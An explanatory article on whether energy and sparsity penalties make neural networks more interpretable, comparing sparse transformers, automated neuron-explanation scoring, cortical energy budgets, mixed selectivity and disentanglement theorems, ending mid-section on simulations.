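# Do energy and sparsity pressures during training make neural networks more interpretable?

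## Kinds of cost and kinds of interpretability

A neural network is a function built from many units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. This function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's *activation*. After training, the weights are the same for every input, while the activations depend on the input.

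Nobody picks the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little to lower a *loss*, a number for how wrong the network's outputs are:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ is one of $n$ training examples, $y_i$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the error on that example. For a language model, the right answer is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the error is large when the model gave that token a low probability. This loss measures only accuracy, so a network can become very accurate without even its makers knowing how it works, which is what interpretability research tries to find out.

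Brains face further constraints because each spike uses energy and each connection takes up space. Researchers can impose similar constraints on an artificial network by training it to minimize $L+\lambda C$, where $C$ measures whatever should be scarce and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. As $\lambda$ rises, training settles on networks with a lower $C$ and usually a somewhat higher loss. Researchers hope that these networks are also easier to understand. Whether they are depends on what $C$ penalizes and on what "understand" means.

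### Where a cost can fall

A penalty on activity discourages large activations. The version closest to metabolism is *activity energy*, the mean squared activation of a layer's neurons. Limiting size usually requires no penalty, since the designer can build a layer with fewer neurons. A penalty on connections can depend on their number or, if the neurons have positions in space, their length. A penalty on the size of the weights shrinks them, usually without removing any.

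Most of the penalties use one of three formulas. For a list of numbers $z$, an L0 penalty counts the nonzero entries, an L1 penalty adds up the absolute values $|z_i|$, and an L2 penalty adds up the squares $z_i^2$. An L1 penalty pushes small values toward zero as hard as large ones, which makes many of them exactly zero. The push from an L2 penalty weakens as a value shrinks, which leaves many small values but few zeros.

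L0 is hard to train on directly because the count does not change as a weight shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, so it provides no direction for gradual adjustment. The usual solution is a hard rule. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each training step, and kept fewer entries as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The equivalent rule for activations is *TopK*, which keeps the K largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model this way on children's stories, with K as low as 8.

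These two rules produce different kinds of sparsity, so the word "sparse" on its own is ambiguous. *Activation sparsity* means that few neurons are active on any one input, though different inputs may activate different neurons. *Weight sparsity* means that most connections are zero on every input. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its blocks, so most of the network is idle at any moment, but Gao and colleagues class it as weight-dense because almost all its weights are nonzero.

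### Why the choice of penalty matters

Suppose two neurons together represent one property of the input, such as "inside a quoted string". One way to do it is the code (1, 0): the first neuron is on, the second off. Rotate that code by 45 degrees and it becomes (0.71, 0.71), with both neurons half involved. If the next layer only multiplies by weights and adds, its weights can absorb the rotation, and the network's outputs come out exactly the same. The loss therefore gives no reason to end up with one code over the other. The penalties differ:

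| Penalty | Cost of (1, 0) | Cost of (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (sum of squares) | 1 | 1 |
| L1 (sum of sizes) | 1 | 1.41 |
| L0 (number of nonzeros) | 1 | 2 |

Rotation never changes a sum of squares, so an L2 cost on either activity or the next layer's weights cannot separate the two codes. L1 and L0 costs can separate them, as can TopK with K = 1, which leaves (1, 0) unchanged but removes half the squared length of (0.71, 0.71). More generally, Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that without sparsity a rotated code may reconstruct the data just as well, so single coordinates need not have stable meanings.

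An L1 penalty favors one neuron per property only when the properties mostly occur separately. If a second property in the example has the code (0, 1), then the code for both properties together is (1, 1), with an L1 penalty of 2. The rotated version is (0, 1.41), with a penalty of only 1.41. When both properties are present in more than about 41% of the inputs that contain either, the rotated code has the lower average penalty, so L1 favors neurons that mix the two.

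A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the summed inputs before they reach it changes the output. Researchers say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*, meaning that its individual neurons are special directions even before any penalty applies. An L2 cost can lead to single-neuron codes there, but only in combination with the nonlinearity.

### What "more interpretable" can mean

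"More interpretable" can mean at least four different things, and a network can improve on one while getting worse on another.

The oldest goal is for each neuron to have one meaning. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. A neuron is *monosemantic* if it responds to one feature and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. Neuroscientists say a neuron has *mixed selectivity* if it responds to a combination of task variables. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition to the definition of a polysemantic neuron: changing its activation must also affect the behavior tied to each of its meanings. One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

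Other researchers care less about single neurons than about small *circuits*. A circuit is a set of nodes (neurons or channels) and edges (nonzero weights) said to carry out one behavior. To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the task loss at 0.15, then counted the remaining edges. They removed, or *ablated*, a node by freezing it at its average activation. The behavior should survive when everything outside the circuit is ablated (sufficiency) and collapse when only the circuit is ablated (necessity). Both checks bear on *faithfulness*, the match between the circuit and what the full model computes. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they spent about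 a researcher-day on each of three circuits to check that a person could follow them.

In a third sense, a network is interpretable if it has modules with separate jobs. *Structural modularity* (Q) measures how much denser the connections within groups of neurons are than they would be in a random graph. *Functional specialization* is the degree to which the groups do different jobs, however they are wired. A high Q doesn't establish specialization, because densely connected groups could all take part in every task. A more direct test is to ablate a group and measure which behaviors change. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of the effect on the target behavior divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviors. If ablating a group lowers accuracy by 60 points on the target task and 20 points on the only other task tested, its specificity is 60/(60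 + 20) = 0.75.

Finally, we can test an explanation by checking whether it predicts what the model will do on inputs that played no part in finding it. This is the most demanding of the four, and unlike measuring circuit size, it can show that an explanation is wrong.

Unlike a count of edges, a prediction can turn out to be false. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that determines whether the model closes one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Because longer text dilutes the average, they predicted that very long nested lists would cause errors. They also predicted errors when a comment contained a stray open bracket. Both predictions held in the full model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ran a similar test on single weights. They set a weight to zero, had a language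 model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and scored the rule on new text. Most nonzero weights failed even in the two sparse models, where about 15% and 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The sparse models also had higher pass rates among weights of similar impact. This comparison matters because a single weight usually has less impact in a dense model, which could explain the overall gap by itself.

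### Scoring neurons automatically

A model can have far more neurons than anyone could inspect, so much of the evidence about single meanings comes from other language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method, using GPT-4 on the neurons of the older GPT-2. GPT-4 reads passages on which a neuron was active and writes a short description. It then gets only the description and some passages, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

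$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed yes-or-no tests that need less. In *detection*, the scoring model sees a whole passage and judges whether the passage activates the neuron. In *fuzzing*, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description.

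Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly tend to be specific but miss its weaker activations, while descriptions based on passages sampled evenly across all activation strengths can be too broad to mean much. These tests also cover only the inputs that activate a neuron. Paulo and colleagues describe a unit that makes the model produce words about reputation, though the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. To catch such cases, they also score descriptions of how intervening on a unit changes the model's output.

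A bigger worry is that a scorer can do well without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 units from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Nearly all the active passages were cut so that the peak activation fell on the middle token. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on marks that Chen rebuilt from the testing code. The language models, which read the descriptions, reached 0.838. In a related baseline from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), even a sparse autoencoder with random weights had an average correlation clearly above zero.

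The method still has some value. Chen found that, on ordinary text cut at random points, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions carried real information. But a score needs a baseline. Comparing two models on the same test is safer than trusting either score alone, though the test could inflate sparse models' scores. When a neuron fires rarely, its firing may be easier to distinguish from inactivity.

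### Why sparsity might help, and why it might not

The simplest argument in favor is that a sparse network has fewer connections to examine. A neuron with five incoming connections is easier to trace than one with five thousand, and a weight of exactly zero needs no explanation. A second argument, illustrated by the rotation example, is that under the right conditions sparsity favors representing features in individual neurons, so a researcher does not have to search for a hidden set of directions.

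However, the task has not become any simpler, so if a network has fewer neurons, each may have to do more of the work. Korznikov and colleagues could observe this because they began with a wide, sparse layer whose neurons were mostly interpretable. When they trained a narrower dense layer to imitate it, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones.

Complexity can also move somewhere the penalty does not apply. Barez and colleagues describe SoLU, an activation function that makes neurons compete so that a few dominate. The suppressed neurons still carried many meanings in small activations, which a later rescaling step could amplify again. The size of the activations therefore overstates how sparse the network is.

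So the dispute is mostly about which quantity stays fixed. Having few active neurons out of a very large number differs from having few neurons in total, though people call both economical.

### What has to stay fixed, and what grew

To assess any claimed gain in interpretability, we therefore need to know whether it holds up against an ordinary model that performs equally well, and which of width, compute, error or the number of parts increased in exchange. The comparison matters because penalties usually hurt performance, and a weaker model may be easier to read only because it does less. A *loss-matched control*, an ordinary model with the same prediction error, rules out this explanation.

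The sparse story model of Korznikov and colleagues is an example. They tested 100 random neurons from each model with a yes-or-no test on which guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866. A dense model with the same loss scored 0.605, so weaker performance does not explain the gain. A dense model of the same width scored 0.667, so width explains little of it. All the models shared one random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown, but the gap is large.

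The sparse model is wider, with 8,192 neurons in each layer compared with 1,024 in the loss-matched dense model. Only eight of the 8,192 are active on a given token, so a single prediction is easier to follow, but a complete catalog of the model would be eight times longer. About 3.5% of the sparse model's neurons were dead (they almost never fired).

The main drawback of weight sparsity is the extra compute it requires. Gao and colleagues found circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable loss, a gain that passes the first part of the test. But their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable ability.

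## The energy cost of firing and sparse codes in the brain

Brains have always had limited energy, so they are a good place to study how scarcity affects neurons. Neurons in the brain signal with *spikes*, brief electrical pulses that travel along the neuron's output fiber, the *axon*. The axon branches to thousands of *synapses*, contacts where a spike releases a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. When that voltage reaches a threshold, the next neuron fires a spike too.

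Most of the energy goes to removing sodium after a spike. Sodium ions rush into the cell during the spike, and more enter the receiving neurons at the synapses. Pumps in the cell membrane push the sodium back out, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three ions.

### How many neurons the cortex can afford

*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) added up these costs for rodents. It attributed 47% of the signaling energy to spikes, 34% to the currents that spikes cause in receiving neurons, and 13% to keeping cells at their resting voltage. Because energy use depends strongly on firing, the paper predicted that the brain would use codes in which at most 15% of neurons are active at once.

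Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled the calculation up to the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Because human neurons have longer fibers and more synapses than rat neurons, he estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. He then worked out how many spikes the cortex has energy for. Measurements of glucose consumption imply that it uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute, half of them for the pumps. Of that half, maintaining resting voltages takes 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes. Divided among 19 billion neurons, that is enough for each to fire 0.16 times per second, or once every six seconds.

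A neuron engaged in a task fires much faster than this. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the energy budget allows only 1 neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, and only if all the others are silent. Lennie also tried relatively extreme assumptions, all chosen to allow more firing. These raised the average to 0.94 spikes per second, which by the same arithmetic still allows only about 1 neuron in 53.

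The early budgets contained a sizable error. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that the sodium flow per spike was four times the minimum needed to produce one, a factor taken from the squid giant axon. In later measurements in the mammalian cortex, the flow was only 24% above the minimum. When Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell recalculated the budget with this figure in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (2012), spikes' share of the energy fell from 47% to 21%, and the share used by currents in receiving neurons rose from 34% to 50%.

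Lennie took his figure for the energy needed to conduct a spike from the 2001 budget, so it was also too high. Scaling it down in the same proportion would raise his average from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second, which hardly changes the conclusion. The effect is limited because receiving neurons use more than half of the energy he attributed to a spike, and the correction doesn't change that part. According to the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, the budgets may also have underestimated the energy synapses use to recycle the packets that hold their chemical signals, which would be an error in the opposite direction.

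All these rates are estimated from energy budgets, and electrode recordings usually give higher ones. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second in rodents. Some of the gap is expected, since a rat's spikes use less energy and its cortex consumes glucose about three times as fast as ours. Lennie also points out that electrodes detect active neurons more easily than silent ones, so recordings probably overstate the average. The exact percentage is uncertain, but the estimate would have to be very wrong for most cortical neurons to be able to fire rapidly at the same time.

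In these budgets, twice as many spikes use roughly twice as much energy. The brain's metabolic energy use is therefore closer to an L1 penalty on firing rates than to activity energy, so it can favor one code over a rotated version of it. Nobody knows exactly what the brain minimizes, but Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, think it is probably related to the number of spikes and the strength of connections.

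### The most efficient firing rate

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued from the 1960s on that sensory systems should remove *redundancy*, the part of a signal that is predictable from the rest, an idea known as *efficient coding*. In 1969 he introduced the phrase "economy of impulses" for the tendency of successive stages of the nervous system to carry equivalent information with less and less firing.

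Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, added the price of firing to this theory. Consider a neuron that either fires or stays silent in each time step, and let $p$ be the probability that it fires. Silence costs 1 unit of energy and firing costs $r$ units. If there is no noise and successive steps are independent, the average information per step, in bits, is the entropy $H(p)$, and the average energy is $E(p)$:

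$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),\qquad E(p)=1+(r-1)p$$

Information alone is greatest at $p=1/2$, when an observer has no idea what the neuron will do next. We want the $p$ that gives the most information per unit of energy, so we set the derivative of $H/E$ to zero:

$$\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[1+(r-1)p\big]=(r-1)\,H(p)$$

After writing out $H(p)$ on the right, most of the terms cancel and leave $\log_2 p=r\log_2(1-p)$. If $x=1-p$ is the probability of silence, then

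$$p=x^{r},\qquad x+x^{r}=1$$

There is a simple way to read this result. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so rare events tell us more. At the optimum, firing costs $r$ times as much as silence and carries exactly $r$ times as much information. Solving the equation for three values of $r$ gives:

| Cost of firing relative to silence (r) | Best firing probability | Bits per neuron per step | Information per unit of energy, relative to firing half the time |
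|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 16.5% | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.21 | 2.5 |

The value of $r$ for a real neuron depends on which energy uses we count. Lennie compares the energy used by a burst of 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds with the energy used by resting for the same time and gets a ratio above 100, so the best fraction of active neurons is about 3%. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* also counts the energy needed to maintain glial cells, which support the neurons, whether or not the neurons fire. This lowers $r$ and raises the best firing probability. On Lennie's figures, the cortex has only enough energy for about a tenth of it to work at the 3% level at any one time.

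Real neurons also vary their firing rates, and a similar argument applies to them. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999) explain that, for a fixed average number of spikes, a noiseless neuron carries the most information if its spike counts follow an exponential distribution, with many low counts and a few high ones.

With $r=100$, each neuron in the efficient code carries about a fifth of a bit per step, so the brain needs nearly five times as many neurons to carry the same information as it would if each fired half the time. It still uses about 60% less energy in total. The story model of Korznikov and colleagues involved the same tradeoff.

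The derivation also doesn't depend on what a neuron's firing means, which matters for interpretability. Suppose a neuron fires for a single feature that is present in 1% of time steps. With $r=100$, it delivers 0.041 bits per unit of energy. Now suppose it also fires for two other features, unrelated to the first and equally rare, and that no two of the three are ever present together. It then fires 3% of the time and delivers 0.049 bits per unit of energy, so the polysemantic neuron is more efficient by this measure. The measure doesn't account for whether the rest of the brain can tell the three features apart, which a real brain would need other neurons to do. Even so, a low firing rate alone is not evidence that a neuron has one meaning.

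### Sparse coding of natural images

The best-known evidence linking sparsity to meaningful neurons comes from vision. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, often respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. The pattern of light and dark that most strongly activates such a neuron is its *receptive field*. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties* (1996), Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a model trained on photographs with a sparsity penalty can learn similar receptive fields.

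Their model rebuilds a small image patch $I(x,y)$ as a sum of learned patterns $\phi_i(x,y)$, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$ that stands for the activity of one neuron. Training minimizes

$$J=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and $\sigma$ sets its scale. They tried several functions for $S$, including the absolute value, which makes the second term an L1 penalty. Another, $\log(1+a^2)$, increases relatively little as a large coefficient grows, so the penalty is lower for one large coefficient than for several medium ones.

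Training alternates between two steps. For each patch, the model searches for the coefficients that minimize $J$ with the patterns held fixed. Then it adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches. Olshausen and Field filtered ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail, then took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from them. They started with 192 random patterns. By the end, nearly all had become small, oriented stripes of light and dark, each at its own position, angle and scale, much like the receptive fields in the visual cortex.

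Olshausen and Field's model doesn't show that saving energy creates edge detectors, because it doesn't include metabolism. Its coefficients can be negative, which a firing rate cannot be, and Olshausen and Field chose the sparsity penalty because they expected a few causes to explain any one natural image. The neurons the model learned also depended on the parts that made up its training images. With the same penalty, it learned single pixels from artificial images built from a few scattered pixels, and gratings from images built from a few gratings that filled the whole patch.

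The statistics of the images therefore determine what the neurons respond to, and the penalty favors descriptions in which few of them are active. Without the penalty, many rotated sets of patterns would reconstruct the patches equally well. The penalty can choose among them only if the images have sparse structure. If the filtered pixels were Gaussian noise, every rotation would be equally sparse on average. Saving energy is only a possible reason for the brain to have such a penalty, and we can't tell from the edge-like fields whether it is the actual one.

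### What mice do when energy runs short

Restricting an animal's food tests the effect of limited energy more directly than adding a penalty to a model. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until the animals weighed 85% of their normal weight. Control mice ate as much as they liked. Before each recording, all the mice could eat until they were full, so that short-term hunger would not explain any difference. The researchers then recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex while the awake mice watched films of natural scenes or moving gratings.

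The neurons of the food-restricted mice fired at the same average rate as those of the controls. They saved energy on the receiving side of their synapses, which accounts for the largest share of the corrected energy budget. Excitatory currents, which push a neuron toward firing, were 29% smaller, and so was the estimated amount of ATP needed to reverse them. A fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that these mice used less energy during visual stimulation.

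Two other changes kept the neurons firing on weaker currents. Their electrical resistance rose by 22%, so a given current moved the voltage further, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold. But these changes also amplified random fluctuations. A weak response to the wrong angle became more likely to cross the threshold, and the range of angles that made a neuron fire became 32% broader.

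The loss of precision made some fine visual distinctions harder. A program that decoded the activity of many neurons distinguished outdoor scenes from scenes of the home cage equally well in both groups, but it confused similar scenes from the same place more often in the food-restricted mice. The researchers also trained mice to swim toward one of two gratings to find a hidden platform. Both groups did equally well when the gratings differed in angle by 10 degrees. The food-restricted mice did worse at 7.5 degrees, but at 5 degrees the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

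Leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, appears to control the change. Food-restricted mice had less leptin, and ten days of supplements restored both their neurons' tuning and the decoding of similar scenes, even though the mice remained on restricted food. This recovery makes permanent damage an unlikely explanation.

The effect may be limited to males, or at least much weaker in females. In a follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024) brought female mice to the same relative weight loss as the males. Leptin fell by only 28% in females, compared with 72% in males. In the females' brains, the rate of ATP use fell by 12% and selectivity for angle by 13%, compared with 24% and 27% in males, and neither drop in females was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect in females, but its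 results fit the idea that the cortex loses precision when it actually cuts its energy use.

When energy ran short, neurons in the male mice became less selective, which counts against the simple view that scarcity makes neurons more selective. Still, a neuron that responds to a wider range of angles encodes the same variable less precisely, and has not acquired a second, unrelated meaning. A few weeks of hunger in an adult animal is also very different from a pressure to save energy throughout development or evolution, when the brain could reorganize its whole code. The result is best taken as evidence that precision requires energy, so it can decline when less energy is available.

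### Neurons that respond to combinations

Most theories of the cortex long assumed that a neuron responds to one thing, a property called *pure selectivity*. The edge-sensitive neurons of the visual cortex are the classic example. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) consider pure selectivity the exception, found mainly where sensory signals enter the brain and where motor commands leave it. They write that most neurons in much of the rest of the cortex respond to several variables.

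They divide mixed selectivity into two kinds. If a neuron's activity is a weighted sum of its responses to each variable, the mixing is *linear*. For example, a neuron might respond to praise in an email and to spoken praise, and most strongly to both together. If no weighted sum fits, the mixing is *nonlinear*, as in a neuron that fires only when a certain cue appears in a certain context.

The argument for nonlinear mixing is that pure neurons limit what the next neuron can compute. Let $S$ be 1 if a cue is present and $C$ be 1 if the animal is in a certain context, and suppose the animal should act only when exactly one of them is 1. A downstream neuron receives $S$ and $C$ from two pure neurons, with weights $w_S$ and $w_C$, and fires if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold $t$. To fire when exactly one input is 1, it needs $w_S>t$ and $w_C>t$. To stay silent otherwise, it needs $t\ge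 0$ when both are 0 and $w_S+w_C\le t$ when both are 1. These conditions contradict each other, since the first two give $w_S+w_C>2t\ge t$.

Adding a neuron that fires only when both $S$ and $C$ are 1, so that its activity is $S\times C$, solves the problem. The downstream neuron can then compute $S+C-2SC$, which equals 1 in exactly the two cases where the animal should act. A neuron that responds to a linear mixture of $S$ and $C$ would not have helped, because the downstream neuron can already form any such mixture. In Tye and colleagues' geometric description, the activity patterns for the four situations lie in a plane when the neurons are pure or linear. A nonlinear neuron lifts the patterns into a third dimension, where a simple readout can separate any group of them from the rest.

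The same flexibility has drawbacks. With $n$ yes-or-no variables there are $2^n$ combinations, too many for a small circuit to represent all at once. Tye and colleagues suggest that brain rhythms and chemical signals select which variables to mix at a given time. A code that keeps every situation distinct also makes it harder to apply what was learned in one situation to another.

The main evidence that brains use such a code comes from the *prefrontal cortex*, a region at the front of the brain important for flexible behavior. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analyzed recordings from monkeys that had to remember which objects they had seen and in what order. Single neurons responded to varied mixtures of the objects, the order and the type of task. The researchers could decode each aspect of the task from the whole population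 even after artificially removing single neurons' selectivity for it. When the monkeys made mistakes, the activity had fewer dimensions. This suggests that the mixing helps with the task, although a lapse of attention could cause both the mistakes and the loss of dimensions.

Researchers disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only a limited amount in either region, with more in the prefrontal cortex. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found that when monkeys compared numbers, some prefrontal neurons were selective only for a number or only for the decision, while others combined them. Whittington and Dorrell go further and suggest that the brain may be more interpretable than is commonly thought. They point to grid cells, which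 fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, and to prefrontal neurons tuned to abstract variables, but they call their broader thesis "a long way from substantiated".

Neurons that fire sparsely can also mix variables. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which mice had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to choose left or right. Some neurons toward the back of the cortex were active for only one combination of the two cues, and a relatively small number of these cells represented the correct direction accurately. If each cue has two equally likely values, a neuron that responds to one value of one cue fires on half the trials, while a neuron that responds to one combination fires on a quarter. Pressure to fire less could therefore favor the mixed neuron.

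A person could still describe such a neuron in a sentence by naming the combination it responds to, so mixed selectivity doesn't always make a neuron hard to understand. Average firing rates seem to be low across the cortex, and the energy budgets give a good reason for this. Neurons with a single simple meaning are much less widespread. They are most common in areas close to sensory input or motor output, and elsewhere they are found alongside neurons with mixed selectivity.

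## When saving energy makes each neuron carry one variable

Some neurons in the brain respond to one variable and others respond to several, and limits on energy may partly explain both. Firing uses energy, and a firing rate cannot be negative. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proved that, given these two facts, a simple linear model that encodes independent variables uses the least energy when each neuron responds to only one variable. Machine learning researchers call such a code *disentangled*, even if several neurons respond to the same variable. Later work found that a weaker condition than independence is enough, and that this condition also predicts when a mixed code uses less energy.

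### Why mixing raises the baseline

Suppose a neuron carries information about two independent variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, which both range from −1 to 1 and average zero. Its activation is a weighted sum of the two plus a constant $b$, called the *bias*:

$$z=0.8\,s_1-0.6\,s_2+b$$

The weighted sum reaches its minimum of −1.4 when $s_1=-1$ and $s_2=1$. Because the variables are independent, this combination will eventually occur, so the neuron needs a bias of 1.4 to keep its firing rate from going below zero. Two separate neurons, one for $0.8\,s_1$ and one for $-0.6\,s_2$, need biases of only 0.8 and 0.6.

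Whittington and colleagues measure activity energy, which is a neuron's mean squared activation. This equals the variance plus the square of the average, and here the average is the bias. Splitting the mixed neuron in two leaves the total variance unchanged, so the difference in energy comes only from the biases. The mixed neuron's squared bias is 1.4² = 1.96, while the separate neurons' squared biases add up to 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00.

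Separating the variables still saves energy when the mixed code also has two neurons. If the second mixed neuron computes $0.6\,s_1+0.8\,s_2$, the pair is a rotated version of the code in which one neuron carries $s_1$ and the other $s_2$. Each mixed neuron needs a bias of 1.4, so their squared biases total 3.92. Each separate neuron needs a bias of 1, for a total of 2. If the variables are uniformly distributed, the variance adds 2/3 to each total, and the separate code uses 42% less energy.

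Without the biases, the two codes would have the same L2 penalty, so this penalty favors single-variable neurons only because firing rates can't be negative.

The same reasoning works for any number of neurons and variables. Let $M_{jk}$ be the weight of variable $k$ in neuron $j$, and let every variable have variance $\sigma^2$ and range from $-a$ to $a$. Whittington and colleagues hold the neurons' total variance at a constant $C$, because otherwise the cheapest code would be silence. With the smallest possible biases, the activity energy is

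$$\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)C+a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}|$$

The first term is the same for every code. The second is positive whenever two variables share a neuron, so the energy is lowest when no neuron has more than one nonzero weight. For the neuron in the example, the second term is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, which is the difference between 1.96 and 1.00.

### A second theorem and its correction

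So far the network has received the variables themselves, whereas real inputs are usually mixtures. The brightness of a pixel, for instance, can depend on an object's color, size and position all at once. The second theorem of Whittington and colleagues covers inputs $x=Ds$, where the matrix $D$ mixes the variables. The neurons must hold enough information for a weighted sum of their activations to rebuild $x$ exactly:

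$$x=Wz+b_x$$

The theorem also requires the columns of $D$ to be perpendicular and equally long, which is roughly true when many measurements mix a few variables at random. Under these conditions, the code that uses the least energy again has one variable per neuron, even though the network never receives the variables separately.

The published proof contained an error, which Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted. The current version carries a corrigendum with two added assumptions. The activations $z$ must be a linear function of the variables, and the total size of the readout weights $W$ must be fixed, where the published theorem only required it to be finite. Without a fixed size, a network could halve its activations, double its readout weights and cut its energy to a quarter, then do the same again, so no code would be the cheapest. (The corrigendum also allows firing rates of exactly zero,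 which the published statement excluded.)

The linearity assumption matters more. The original proof overlooked the fact that activations can contain a part that cancels out in the readout. A nonlinear code can use this part to keep firing rates nonnegative more cheaply than a bias does. In the corrigendum's counterexample, two variables are uniform between −1 and 1, and four neurons encode the mixtures

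$$u=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

One neuron fires in proportion to $u$ when $u$ is positive, and another fires in proportion to $-u$ when $u$ is negative. The other two do the same for $v$. No neuron needs a bias, and the readout recovers $u$ and $v$ by subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's in each pair. All four neurons mix the two variables, because $u$ and $v$ each do, yet their activity energy is 2/3, half the 4/3 of the best linear code with readout weights of the same size.

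No nonnegative code with readout weights of that size can use less energy than 2/3. Four neurons that split $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same way, without mixing them, also use exactly 2/3, because $u^2+v^2=s_1^2+s_2^2$. The mixed code and the best unmixed one therefore use the same energy, so minimizing energy doesn't favor either. This gap in the theory matters because a ReLU neuron can easily carry just the positive half of a variable.

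Pairs of neurons like these exist in the retina, where ON cells signal increases in light and OFF cells signal decreases. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, worked out when such a split saves energy for a single variable $I$ whose lowest value is zero. It stops helping once

$$P(I=0)>\frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle}$$

where angle brackets denote averages. For a variable that is often zero and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is 3/7. If the variable is zero more than about 43% of the time, a single channel is cheaper.

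### What the simulations found

Since the theorems don't cover nonlinear codes, the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments. Whittington and colleagues trained networks on an ordinary prediction loss plus penalties on negative activations, squared activations and squared weights. In some networks, a ReLU replaced the penalty on negative activations. The weight penalty stops the network from shrinking its activations and compensating with larger weights.

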